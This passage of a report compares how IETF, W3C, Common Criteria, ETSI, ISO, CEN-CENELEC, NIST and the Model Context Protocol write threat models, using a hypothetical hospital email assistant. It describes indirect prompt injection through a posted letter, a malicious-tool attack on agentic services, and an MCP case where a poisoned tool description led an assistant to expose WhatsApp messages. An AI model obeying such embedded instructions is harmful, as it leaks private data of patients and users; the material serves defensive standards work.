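Lodderstedt and colleagues also listed and numbered the attackers. A1 runs websites and servers, A2 controls the network, A3 can read the authorization server's response, A4 can read the client's request, and A5 has obtained a token. The numbers let a developer trace a rule back to its reason. For example, clients should send a hash of the secret in the first step of PKCE because A4 could read the secret if they sent it directly. A hospital could likewise number its attackers and write next to each control which ones it stops.

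The 2013 threat model is informational, so nobody has to follow it. The 2025 document is a Best Current Practice that sets requirements and updates the original specification. It adds to the older security advice without replacing it, so developers need both. The IETF listed the threat model in its notice for the *Last Call*, the final round of public comment, as one of the draft's normative references, the documents readers need to apply the draft. It had to flag this because a binding document normally relies only on documents of at least equal standing.

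RFC 9700 warns that its new rules may break existing connections. A future version of the standard, OAuth 2.1, will include these rules. Until then, a hospital that wants a supplier to follow them should name "RFC 9700" in the contract, since the supplier could argue that "OAuth 2.0" alone doesn't require them.

#### New attacks, one of them on AI services

Researchers kept finding attacks. According to the IETF (2025) chat log, participants in a September 2025 meeting of the OAuth group discussed whether to update RFC 9700 or publish a second document under the same Best Current Practice number. One participant, Pieter Kasselman, expected new issues to keep appearing forever and suggested a mechanism for updates.

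The group chose an update, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), and its 6 July 2026 version covers four attacks. In one, a malicious authorization server gives an honest server's address as its own. The client signs a login credential that names that address as the intended recipient and sends it to the attacker, who can use it to impersonate the client at the honest server. The draft requires clients exposed to this attack to name either the server's unique identifier or the exact address that receives the credential, or to prevent the attack another way, such as by using a different key for each server.

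Another attack concerns services that connect to many tools for their users, and the authors give agentic AI services as an example. Outsiders can contribute tools to some of these services. The attack works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker contributes a malicious tool.
2. A victim starts to connect it. The attacker uses this to steal a login code that an honest tool's server, say a mailbox provider's, has issued for the victim.
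3. The attacker opens a connection to the honest tool under their own account and inserts the stolen code.
4. The service links the victim's mailbox to the attacker's account.

The attack succeeds if the service does not track which tool a code belongs to. Training the model to resist hostile instructions would not help, because the model is not involved. The hospital's assistant has a single built-in email tool, so it is probably safe for now. It would become vulnerable if the hospital let staff add tools from a public catalogue and the software behind the catalogue had this flaw.

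The draft expires in January 2027 unless the group renews or publishes it, and its requirements may still change. It covers logins and permissions, so a team building an agent would need to look elsewhere for guidance on prompt injection.

### Threat documents for routing and attestation

A separate document can also cover several specifications. SRv6 steers data through a network by putting a list of waypoints in each packet, and its rules are spread over many RFCs. *Segment Routing over IPv6 (SRv6) Security Considerations* (Buraglio, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2026) assesses nine of them together. In October 2026 the document was in the RFC Editor's queue, close to publication.

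The document classifies attackers by whether they are inside or outside the operator's network, whether they are on the traffic's path, and whether they target the data itself, the routing decisions or the management software. It then links each attack to its effects and describes existing defences, but adds no new security mechanism.

Most of the analysis depends on a requirement in one of the nine RFCs that operators filter traffic at the edge of their network. With the filters in place, only insiders can carry out most of the attacks. If somebody removes or misconfigures a filter, according to the analysis, the network may stay open to outsiders without anyone noticing a fault. An author who looked at the nine specifications one by one could easily miss how much their security depends on this requirement.

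The narrow scope excludes connections between separate networks, general weaknesses of the underlying internet protocol, and eavesdropping on users' data, which encryption elsewhere can prevent. Buraglio and colleagues also acknowledge that real deployments may use protocols outside the nine. In an early review, Christian Huitema called the evaluation methodical and the threat model well constructed, and asked only for small corrections. His comments appear in Tal Mizrahi's reply, *draft-ietf-spring-srv6-security-11 early Secdir review*.

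Guidance for remote attestation is at a much earlier stage. Attestation lets one machine prove to another what hardware and software it is running, and private inference services depend on it. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2025) argues that attestation is complicated enough to need its own rules for Security Considerations sections. Authors would have to explain how their design deals with a list of known attacks, and could state exactly what level of authentication it is meant to provide.

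One of Sardar's objections matters to the hospital. The general architecture for attestation allows a machine to send unsigned evidence about itself if the connection is authenticated and protected. He replies that this defeats the purpose of attestation, because the chain of proof no longer leads back to the hardware maker. If the hospital's provider sent unsigned evidence, the hospital would learn almost nothing beyond the fact that it came from the provider, whose honesty is in doubt.

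The draft is one person's proposal, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Sardar has since replaced the 2025 text, and the July 2026 version is still a work in progress.

### Attempts to revise RFC 3552

The general rules are more than 23 years old, and several people have tried to change them. Nir and Westerlund (2016) drafted a complete replacement. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, and this one lapsed in February 2017.

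The most sustained attempt came from the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that looks after the long-term design of the internet. In 2020 it set up the *Internet Threat Model (model-t)* programme because threats and the machines at either end of a connection had changed since 2003. One organiser explained in the thread *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution* (2020) that they wanted to extend the old threat model without removing anything from it.

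Rescorla, who had co-written the original, was unconvinced. Signing as Ekr in *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution*, he argued that the guidelines exist to make designers describe the security of their protocols, and that the threat model gives them a common starting point. He and his colleagues had documented a model people already agreed on. Critics complained that the model ignored mass surveillance and traffic analysis. Rescorla answered that its attacker can already observe all communications, so the complaint was mostly about emphasis.

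That is a good answer about surveillance, but a writer who accepts the common starting point still doesn't have to discuss whether the provider is honest. The OAuth threat model covers dishonest parties, although the starting point didn't require it.

In *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* (the misspelling is in the title), Arkko and Farrell (2020) proposed a small change to the wording of the starting assumption that all the end systems are sound. Designers would assume this only of the end system they are protecting. Arkko and Farrell also wanted to remind designers that they can limit the damage if the other parties are compromised or act against that system's interests. Under this wording, the author of the invented prompt protocol could no longer assume that the provider is honest. They also proposed a warning that the size of encrypted messages can reveal their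 content.

Arkko and Farrell kept the changes short because everyone who writes an RFC has to apply these rules, and most cannot spend much time on them.

None of this became policy. Arkko and Farrell last revised their draft in February 2021, and it expired that August. *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections* (McFadden and Mills, 2020) proposed studying published sections before rewriting the rules, but it also expired. The IAB closed its programme on 13 September 2022. In its closing notice, it called the topic important but left changes to the policy on security considerations to the IETF. *A User-Focused Internet Threat Model* (Lazanski, 2023) made a further proposal that would have included the security of end systems.

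The 2003 text is still in force. *RFC Errata* (2025) lists two formal updates to it, neither of which changes the assumption about end systems. One covers the short-lived identification numbers that protocols use, and RFC Editor's *BCP 72* now groups it with the 2003 text. The other retires old versions of an encryption protocol.

IETF reviewers now go a little further than the text. They still assume the Internet threat model unless authors disclaim it, but they also ask authors to explain clearly how far each party has to be trusted. An author who left the provider out of the prompt protocol's analysis could expect a question about it.

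### W3C's guide

The IETF's rules specify what a section must contain. W3C's guide is more concerned with how a group arrives at that content while it can still change the design. Its five questions are:

1. What is being specified?
2. Who may use it or be affected by it?
3. What can go wrong, and who may be harmed as a result?
4. How does the group respond to each threat, and where is that response written down?
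5. Is the analysis good enough for the current stage?

The question about people has no equivalent among Shostack's four questions. W3C wants groups to include people who never use the technology and to ask who bears the consequences when something goes wrong. For an assistant that sends email, this would include the family doctor who acts on a false dose in one of its emails.

The second half of the fourth question helps most in making a threat model checkable. For each threat, the group records an outcome and exactly where that outcome appears. The outcome may be a requirement, a warning to implementers, an assumption, a reason for accepting the threat, or a transfer to someone else. A group that transfers a threat should name who is expected to handle it and explain why that is reasonable.

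Suppose a W3C group wrote a specification for assistants that send email from a web page. Part of its mapping might look like this:

| ID | Threat | Response | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Hostile document triggers an email | Reduce | Requirement that software check each recipient against an approved list |
| T2 | Approver does not read the message | Accept | Security Considerations, with the reason |
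| T3 | Model provider reads prompts | Transfer to the website's owner | Assumption that the owner has chosen and vetted the provider |
| T4 | Reply times reveal other users' questions | Transfer to the maker of the serving engine | Note to implementers |

The table shows that only T1 leads to a requirement. It also helps reviewers spot weak transfers. For example, most website owners cannot vet a model provider, so a reviewer might reasonably reject the assumption behind T3.

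W3C asks groups to consider implementations with ordinary programming errors as well as perfect ones, since errors are inevitable. Some AI serving engines have had such errors, reusing one request's stored values in another. Groups that start threat modeling late can work backwards from the security decisions already in their specification, identifying the threat each one addresses.

The guide is not yet binding. W3C's Security Interest Group has endorsed it, but W3C itself and its members have not. Parts of it are unfinished, including the chapter on writing a Security Considerations section.

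#### Where the threat model goes

W3C lets a group put a small threat model directly in the specification's Security Considerations section. The group can publish a larger one separately, for example as a Group Note, a document with no binding requirements.

A specification with a separate threat model still needs its own security and privacy sections. These summarise the relevant threats, point to the responses, and link to the full document. W3C also encourages groups to include an index in the specification that lists only each threat's identifier and name. For the email assistant, the index would be the first two columns of the table above. A developer could quickly spot "T4: Reply times reveal other users' questions" and look up the details only if the product had a shared cache.

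The guide does not define "small", so each group decides. Sporny (2026), who works on several new W3C specifications, planned for their security and privacy sections to point to a threat model, either in the same document or in a separate one.

W3C wants the resulting threat model to be public unless there is a clear reason against it. Some people worry that a list of threats helps attackers more than defenders. W3C considers this effect modest at best, but it cites slides by Simone Onofri, one of its own staff, rather than any data. The argument is plausible for a web standard, whose text attackers can study anyway, but less convincing for a single hospital. An attacker who read that the hospital's dose check does not yet account for new prescriptions would learn something that no public specification contains.

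### Models that several specifications share

Many web specifications face the same threats, and W3C hopes groups will write models that others can reuse and extend. The guide includes a deliberately minimal threat model for the World Wide Web as an example. It has nine parties and components: a user, two kinds of administrator, a browser, a web server, a server that looks up addresses, website companies, internet providers and public officials.

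The example lists ten threats in four groups, according to where they arise. *Target* threats, such as a fake website, are those the technology was designed to counter. *Implementation* threats include stolen keys, *external* threats include future quantum computers, and *dependency* threats come from other protocols the Web relies on. Each entry lists the affected parts of the diagram, the checklist category and one or more numbered responses. For instance, the response to data changing in transit is an integrity check on every message, which W3C classes as "reduce".

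In the draft, the identifiers R7, R8 and R10 each still refer to two different responses. R8, for example, is "test suites" under one threat and "extensible cryptography" under another, so if a specification cited R8 today, readers could not tell which response it meant.

The example also differs from the IETF's approach by leaving attackers out of the diagram. W3C argues that nobody can describe every attacker, and that assumptions about attackers' limits may hide a weakness, whereas a group can describe its own system thoroughly. Rescorla and Korver instead define a threat model by the attacker's capabilities. The hospital needs to describe both its system and what an attacker can do, because its conclusions about the letters depend on whether the provider is honest. A team that followed W3C's example would have to record the provider's honesty as an assumption.

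W3C's threat model for decentralized credentials, which incorporates the results of the Berlin workshop, has a narrower subject. An issuer, such as a government office, gives a person a digital credential, and the person later shows it to a verifier, such as a bank. Different specifications cover the credential's format and how to request it, but some threats involve the whole process. For example, an issuer might be able to learn where people show their credentials without any single specification being at fault. The W3C guide also adds "data objects" to the usual diagram elements, because a recipient can check whether anyone has altered a signed credential even after it crosses a trust boundary. A letter from the heart clinic could work the same way if the clinic signed it electronically.

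A specification that relies on a shared threat model inherits its omissions. The minimal model assumes that the web server answers requests correctly, and leaves everything behind the server to other analyses. That may be enough for a web page about train times. If the specification for the email assistant relied on this model alone, it couldn't include T4, because the model doesn't cover the shared cache.

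## How do ETSI, ISO and NIST divide threats from requirements?

W3C and the IETF write mainly for people who build or review a technology. Other standards also have to serve assessors, who decide whether a product or company conforms. An assessor needs to know which threats the product is supposed to resist, and standards bodies disagree about who should work that out. Common Criteria, which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as ISO/IEC 15408, has the strictest rules on this.

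### Common Criteria

Laboratories use Common Criteria to evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls. A *protection profile* describes the security needs for a type of product. A manufacturer writes a *security target* for its own product and may claim that the target conforms to a profile. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against the target.

A profile starts with a definition of the security problem, which has three parts:

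- *threats*, each of which names an attacker, an asset and a harmful action
- *assumptions* about the surroundings in which people will use the product
- *organisational security policies*, which are rules that the buyer imposes

The authors then write *security objectives*, short statements of how to solve the problem. Some objectives are for the product and others are for its surroundings. Finally, the authors turn each product objective into requirements, most of which they take from a catalogue in Part 2 of the standard. They have to show that every threat, assumption and policy leads to at least one objective, that every product objective leads to at least one requirement, and that nothing is there without a reason. (The 2022 edition also permits a shorter form, in which authors connect threats directly to requirements.)

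Suppose several hospitals write a profile for assistants that send email. The posted letter from abuse case 1 would go through the chain like this:

| Part of the profile | Label | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | T.LETTER | Someone who can post a letter but has no login makes the assistant email them a patient's file |
| Assumption | A.RECORDS | Staff who enter addresses on patients' records are careful and honest |
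| Policy | P.APPROVAL | A member of staff approves every email about a patient |
| Product objective | O.RECIPIENT | The product sends email only to addresses on the patient's record |
| Product objective | O.APPROVAL | The product sends nothing until a member of staff has approved it |
| Objective for the surroundings | OE.RECORDS | The hospital vets these staff and trains them to check each address |
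| Requirements | FDP_IFC.1, FDP_IFF.1 | The product enforces a rule on outgoing email, based on the recipient's address and the approval |

T.LETTER leads to O.RECIPIENT, which leads to the two requirements at the bottom. FDP_IFC.1 is a standard sentence with blanks for the name of a policy and the information it covers. FDP_IFF.1 has blanks for the policy's rules. A.RECORDS can lead only to an objective for the product's surroundings, because no product can make a hospital's staff honest.

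The chain is useful when something changes. If the hospitals stopped putting letters into the index, they could follow T.LETTER to the address rule and ask whether they still needed that rule. They would also see that the approval rule should stay, because it has a separate reason, P.APPROVAL.

The laboratory also attacks the product. Evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it takes. The letter might score 1 point for taking up to a week, 1 for an easy opportunity, and 0 for everything else. Even if it took an expert to word the hidden instruction, which adds 6 points, the total would be only 8. A product fails at every level of vulnerability testing if an attack with 9 points or fewer works, so an assistant that followed the hidden instruction could not pass.

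That result depends on someone having written T.LETTER or a similar threat. Common Criteria treats the security problem definition as "axiomatic", so an evaluation does not cover how it was derived. The evaluators check that each threat is properly worded and that the security objectives address it, but not whether any threats are missing. If the hospitals had not known about cache timing attacks, their profile could have a faultless chain from threats to requirements, and a certified product could still leak patients' questions.

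A protection profile also cannot easily include a threat that its authors cannot counter, because every threat it lists needs objectives that remove or at least reduce it. An RFC, by contrast, has to describe attacks that succeed against the protocol. The hospitals probably cannot stop a model provider from reading prompts. They could leave that threat out or write an assumption that the provider is honest. Either would satisfy an evaluator, so a buyer should read the assumptions before the requirements.

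### ETSI's method for people who write standards

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, adapted this approach for its own authors. Its specification TS 102 165-1 sets out a method for threat, vulnerability and risk analysis, known as TVRA, which builds on Common Criteria. ETSI divides the work into ten steps, which come down to the following:

1. Define the system and its boundary.
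2. Set security objectives and derive general requirements from them.
3. List the assets.
4. Identify the weaknesses, the threats that could exploit them, and the incidents that would result.
5. Estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, and combine them into a risk.
6. Choose possible countermeasures and compare their costs and benefits.
7. Write detailed requirements for the countermeasures worth having.

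Analysts using TVRA estimate likelihood from much the same factors as a Common Criteria laboratory, such as time and expertise. ETSI adds a comparison of costs and benefits, so analysts can decide that a countermeasure isn't worth its cost and record why. In a protection profile, the threat leads to a requirement regardless of that cost.

The analysis and the resulting standard can be separate documents. For communication between road vehicles, ETSI published the TVRA as a technical report, TR 102 893, and put the security requirements in other documents. A car maker can therefore benefit from the analysis by meeting the requirements, without reading the report.

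### ETSI's baseline for AI

ETSI took a different approach with AI. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) contains 13 principles that run from design to disposal. Principle 3 requires developers and operators to find the threats to their own systems, as the standard does not list threats with a requirement for each.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters here.

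| Provision | Who | What they do | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers and operators | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Shall |
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers and operators | Review the threat model regularly and cover attacks specific to AI | Should |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Not specified | Address the risks of each new or changed setting | Shall |
| 5.1.3-1.2 | Developers | Manage the risks of functions the system doesn't need | Shall |
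| 5.1.3-1.3 | Operators | Apply controls, considering cost and their own tolerance for risk | Shall |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers, then operators | Pass on threats that developers cannot resolve | Shall |
| 5.1.3-3 | Operators | Get assurance that outside parties can handle the risks they are responsible for | Should |

The hospital is probably both a developer, because it wrote the application, and an operator, because it runs the assistant. The model's provider is a developer too. The hospital and the provider would therefore each have to analyse threats for their own part of the system.

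The fuzzing study shows why the provision on settings is useful. One combination of valid settings made other users of a serving engine wait more than a thousand times longer. A provider that analysed its engine only at launch and later switched on such a combination would have broken a requirement.

Provision 5.1.3-2 requires information about remaining threats to be passed along the supply chain. If the provider cannot hide differences in response time, it has to tell the hospital, so that the hospital can include them in its own threat model. The hospital then has to tell its end-users, the nurses and patients. The family doctor who receives the assistant's emails isn't an end-user. ETSI calls such people "affected entities" and defines them as those who are "not directly affected" by AI systems. That definition fits the doctor poorly, because the doctor may act on a false dose. The only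 provision that mentions affected entities recommends supporting them during and after an incident.

#### Which attacks the baseline names

Principle 3 gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of AI-specific attacks. In model inversion, an attacker infers information about the training data from a model's outputs. In membership inference, an attacker finds out whether a particular record was in that data. All three attacks concern training data. The hospital doesn't train any models, so if it analysed only these attacks, it would study the threats it can do least about.

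The posted letter is an indirect prompt injection, a term that ETSI uses only in the introduction. The letter comes under another requirement, 5.1.2-2, which says developers and operators have to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI defines these as attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which describes the letter well. An assessor who knew about prompt injection could therefore insist that the system withstand it, though one who worked from the examples might not think of it.

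The provisions on threat analysis also don't require anyone to write the analysis down. The closest requirement is 5.1.2-1, which says that a developer or operator deciding whether to create a system must document the security risks and the strategies for reducing them. An assessor could ask for that document, but no provision requires anyone to make it public.

#### What ETSI left to other documents

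The baseline has no normative references, so a developer can conform without consulting any other document. It has 25 informative references, ten of them under Principle 3. These include the OWASP AI Exchange, the mitigations page of MITRE ATLAS, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks. The baseline cites the 2023 edition of the taxonomy, which NIST had replaced nine months before ETSI published the European standard. Under ETSI's rules, a dated reference means that edition only, so a developer who followed the reference would read an outdated list.

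ETSI also has its own threat ontology, TS 104 050, which isn't among the 25. ETSI refers to a technical report, TR 104 128, for examples of how to implement the provisions, and to TS 104 216 for guidance on assessing conformity. A developer may therefore use separate documents for the duties, examples and assessment, and still has to get the list of threats from another organisation.

ETSI first published the baseline in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. The European standard followed in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

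### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO and IEC, by contrast, have published a standard about the threats themselves. Work on ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), began in 2022, and it came out on 14 October 2026. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems. Its stated aim is to inform them about the consequences of AI-specific threats throughout a system's life, and about how to detect and mitigate those threats.

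ISO27001security, an independent website about ISO's security standards, described the draft as giving each threat, such as model theft, about a page. Each page was to describe the threat, the possible consequences of an attack, and how to detect and mitigate it. Threats are therefore the standard's main subject rather than an appendix to a set of requirements.

This does not make them binding. They may count as normative in ISO's wide sense, but the scope of ISO/IEC 27090 is only to inform. If the hospital's provider claimed to "comply with ISO/IEC 27090", the hospital should ask what the provider had done. The hospital would learn more from a list of the threats in the standard with the provider's answer to each.

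ISO27001security criticizes the published version for dealing mostly with deliberate attacks by capable adversaries. The hospital would therefore have to look elsewhere for its abuse case 10, in which a receptionist means no harm. ISO27001security also criticizes the published version's focus on detecting threats. That focus might suggest that controls cannot work against an attack that nobody notices, although the hospital's limit on email addresses can.

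### The European draft on AI cybersecurity

CEN and CENELEC, which together with ETSI are the EU's recognised standards organisations, are writing a third kind of document, a cybersecurity standard to support the AI Act. Once the EU has published the reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that systems conforming to it meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

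The draft, prEN 18282, is for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, although others can use it. An assistant that finds letters and sends emails may not be in that class. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) arranges the work in this order:

1. Determine the circumstances, including the assets and how people will use the system (clause 6).
2. Identify vulnerabilities (clause 7).
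3. Identify threats, and link them to vulnerabilities and measures (clause 8).
4. Decide which risks are relevant and which to accept (clause 9).
5. Select and implement measures (clause 10).
6. Test them (clause 11).
7. Document all of it, with a separate heading for threats (clause 12).

The threats appear in several places. In the main text, Clause 8 covers the process for finding threats and the scope of AI-specific threats. Clause 10, also in the main text, groups the measures by type of attack, so its headings form a short list of threats: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks, model flaws, and threats related to generative AI. Examples of threats are in Annex A, which is informative, and the AI-specific assets are in Annex D, which is normative.

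That split is unusual but defensible. A system's assets change slowly, while new attacks appear every month, so a list of assets is easier to put in binding text than a list of attacks.

#### How the draft would treat the hospital's cases

Clause 10 has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the first five types of attack. Threats related to generative AI have one heading with no subdivisions. In the German edition of the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the section on generative AI begins on the same page as the next clause, so it takes up less than a page, while data poisoning takes up about two. This division of space would suit a company that trains a classifier much better than a hospital that rents a language model.

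The definitions fit the hospital better. CEN-CENELEC defines indirect prompt injection as instructions that an attacker embeds in data the system will later process, such as documents or retrieved information. The posted letter fits this definition exactly. It is less clear whether the forged letter with the false dose counts as data poisoning. The definition of that term extends to data used "during inference or retrieval processes", which would include the letter, but the standard's scope describes it only as manipulation of the training dataset. If the wider meaning applies, the hospital gets five sets of measures for abuse case 2.

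Other cases fall outside the draft's scope. The draft covers only AI-specific security and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A search that ignores patients' permissions (case 3) is an old kind of mistake, so it probably belongs under those standards. The draft also addresses resilience against unauthorised third parties, but the employee who copies files by asking permitted questions (case 4) is authorised. A hospital could therefore conform to prEN 18282 and still have to deal with much of its own list.

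The draft lets a provider use another measure if a technique isn't reasonably attainable for a certain type of system, as long as the provider justifies it in the technical documentation. An assessor would then have to judge that justification instead of checking for the technique. The scope says there will be "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, and clause 11 has headings for acceptance criteria and for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. How much an assessor can check will depend largely on how precise those criteria and assumptions are.

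#### Status

National standards bodies began collecting comments on the draft on 7 May 2026. The comment period in Serbia ended on 6 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from ISS, the national standards institute. CEN-CENELEC then planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027.

Standards are often delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026, only the one on quality management had been published as a harmonised standard. Partly because of the missing standards, the EU has postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act until 2 December 2027.

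To catch up, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the formal vote if the result of the enquiry is positive. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18282, the first edition may still omit a threat that someone pointed out as missing in June 2026.

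### NIST's separate publications

NIST keeps threats and requirements in different publications. AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks, while SP 800-53 catalogues more than a thousand security controls and enhancements for all kinds of information systems. Most of these controls have nothing to do with AI, and NIST is now writing *control overlays* to connect the catalogue to AI. The *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance derived by tailoring a standard baseline.

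For the hospital, an overlay might select the long-standing control AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", and add guidance that an assistant's email tool should accept only addresses on file.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The hospital's assistant fits the first when it summarises a letter and the third when it sends an email. The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it COSIS to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence". NIST did not change its older documents, so finding them all requires searching for both names. The "SI" in the new name can also be confused with the existing SI family of controls in SP 800-53, "System and Information Integrity", which includes SI-10 on input validation.

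NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a set of security outcomes that organisations can aim for, and its Cyber AI Profile applies the framework to AI. Despite its name, the Cyber AI Profile has little in common with a protection profile, which must state a threat, policy or other reason for each requirement.

#### Where the overlays get their threats

In January 2026 NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for discussion at a workshop, with proposed content for two reports, one on the overlays' general method and one on predictive AI. For the project as a whole, NIST plans to draw on three existing publications rather than start with a new threat analysis: AI 100-2, the secure development practices in SP 800-218A, and AI 800-1, a draft on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models. Only AI 100-2 is a catalogue of attacks, so it is presumably the main source of threats. The overlays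 concentrate on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users in each use case.

The hospital inherits that source's limits. The taxonomy only loosely covers timing attacks on a shared cache, and it leaves out harm that involves no adversary. An overlay could still include a control that helps with either, because SP 800-53 controls are general. But nobody would have selected the control for that reason, so a team short of money might drop it.

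The links between the publications were also unfinished. In January 2026 NIST said developers could benefit from a mapping of SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and AI 800-1, if resources allowed. In October 2026 the outline for predictive AI was still the most recent overlay text on the project's page, so the hospital had no overlay for either of its two use cases.

SP 800-53 does require organizations to look for threats. Control RA-3 requires a risk assessment that identifies threats to the system and vulnerabilities in it. An enhancement, SA-11(2), requires developers to do threat modelling, but NIST's standard baselines don't include it, so an overlay would have to add it. If one does, NIST will be both pointing to a list of threats and requiring developers to look for threats themselves.

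### What an assessor can check

These documents state the threats, require their users to identify them, or refer to a list that someone else maintains.

| Practice | Clearest example | What an assessor can check | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the threats | A Common Criteria protection profile | Each threat leads to a requirement, and the product meets it under test | A threat that the authors omitted or assumed away |
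| Require the user to find them | ETSI's EN 304 223 | An analysis exists, somebody keeps it up to date, and the controls match it | A threat that neither the team nor the assessor thought of |
| Point to a list | NIST's overlays | Each entry on the list has an answer | A threat that isn't on the list, or the whole list if using it is optional |

When a standard *states the threats*, two assessors should reach similar results because both work from the same text. They can also test the product against each threat. But the standard's writers have to know the product in advance. A profile for email assistants can include T.LETTER, because every such assistant reads outside text and sends messages, but not a threat that exists only because one hospital's patients and staff share an account with the provider.

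A standard that *requires its user to find the threats* can cover that case, but it gives the assessor much less to check against. In the student experiment with STRIDE, teams found very different numbers of threats in the same system. Under ETSI's provision 5.1.3-1, an assessor who checked only that an analysis existed would have to pass them all. To fail a weak team, the assessor would need to know which threats it had missed, which means doing the threat modelling themselves. ETSI recommends but does not require independent testers with skills relevant to the system, which should help.

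An assessor can still check some things without redoing the analysis, starting with dates. If the provider changed its engine's settings in May and last updated its analysis in March, it has probably broken provision 5.1.3-1.1. The assessor can also test whether the analysis had any effect by picking a threat from the document, asking where the control is, and trying it. Finally, the assessor can check whether the provider has told the hospital about any threats it could not resolve. A provider with no unresolved threats would deserve some suspicion, since ETSI warns that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems despite the controls.

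*Pointing to a list* gives the assessor something definite to work through, provided that the reference is binding and specifies an edition. ETSI's references specify editions for some lists but aren't binding. NIST's overlays won't be binding either unless a law, an agency or a contract makes them compulsory, because NIST lets organisations borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. Without such a requirement, an assessor can check only the controls that the organisation chose. SP 800-53A, a companion to NIST's catalogue, gives procedures for checking them through documents, interviews and tests. An assessor can use these procedures to establish that the email tool rejects unknown addresses, but not whether the organisation chose enough controls.

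The shared cache is the hardest of the hospital's cases under all three practices. Anyone writing a profile would have to know how a serving engine works, as would the team or the assessor under ETSI's baseline. An assessor using one of the public lists could easily tick "information disclosure" after looking only at the access rights to the letters.

The draft prEN 18282 might do better because it combines the practices. Its binding text covers some types of attack, a process for finding others, and a list of assets to start from. A team that had to account for every listed asset might ask who can observe a patient's question, even if no listed attack suggested doing so. That depends on whether Annex D lists patients' questions, or the stored keys and values computed from them, as assets.

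## What do specifications and services built for AI publish?

ETSI, ISO and NIST write for all kinds of AI systems, so they have to describe threats in general terms. Designers of a single protocol or service can be more exact because they know its components and whom its users must trust. They also want people to adopt it, so the attacks they exclude deserve as much attention as the ones they list.

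### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data. The application contains a *client*, which connects to a *server*, the program that offers the tool. If the hospital replaced its built-in email tool with one from a supplier, the supplier's program would be the server, even if it ran on the hospital's own computer.

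MCP's maintainers put duties in the specification, descriptions of attacks in a separate guide, and exclusions in a security policy.

The firmest requirements concern logins and access tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, requires clients to use PKCE, OAuth's one-time secret, and to stop if the authorization server does not support it. It also requires developers to follow the security rules in a numbered draft of OAuth 2.1, a standard the IETF has not finished.

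The wording is weaker where the model decides to use a tool. The Model Context Protocol overview states that hosts (the applications) "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the same page gives "must" its formal meaning only in capital letters, and here it is in lower case. The overview also states that the protocol cannot enforce such principles, and says only that developers "SHOULD" build consent into their applications. A supplier whose assistant sends email without asking anyone could argue that it still conforms to the protocol.

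The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, criticises how much the protocol leaves to developers. Authorization was optional, many implementations omitted it, and an approved server could often change its behaviour without new approval. In one example, researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool description manipulated the assistant into exposing WhatsApp messages. The description was harmless at installation and became malicious only after the server's second use.

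#### One attack, from description to rule

The August 2026 edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes each attack with its countermeasures. *Token passthrough* is the easiest to trace from the guide to the specification.

Suppose a thief steals a token that a login service issued for the hospital's staff rota. The thief presents it to the email server, which forwards it to the mail company without checking what it is for. The mail company assumes the email server has checked the token, and sends the thief's message. Its logs may show the wrong sender, which makes the incident harder to investigate.

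The guide's remedy is a single sentence that forbids servers to accept tokens issued for anything else. The specification divides the work between client and server:

1. When the client asks for a token, it names the server it wants to use.
2. The server rejects any token that the login service did not issue for that server.
3. If the server has to call another service, it obtains a separate token and never forwards the one it received.

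An assessor can test the second rule by sending the server a valid token issued for a different service. The first rule is fully effective only if the authorization server can tie tokens to a named recipient, which some cannot do.

The rules are exact enough for developers to recognise a breach in existing software. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, an entry in a public issue tracker, reports that a program called rmcp-openapi-server forwards clients' tokens unchanged to the services behind it. The entry quotes the specification's ban on this practice, but warns that complying would cause several other problems.

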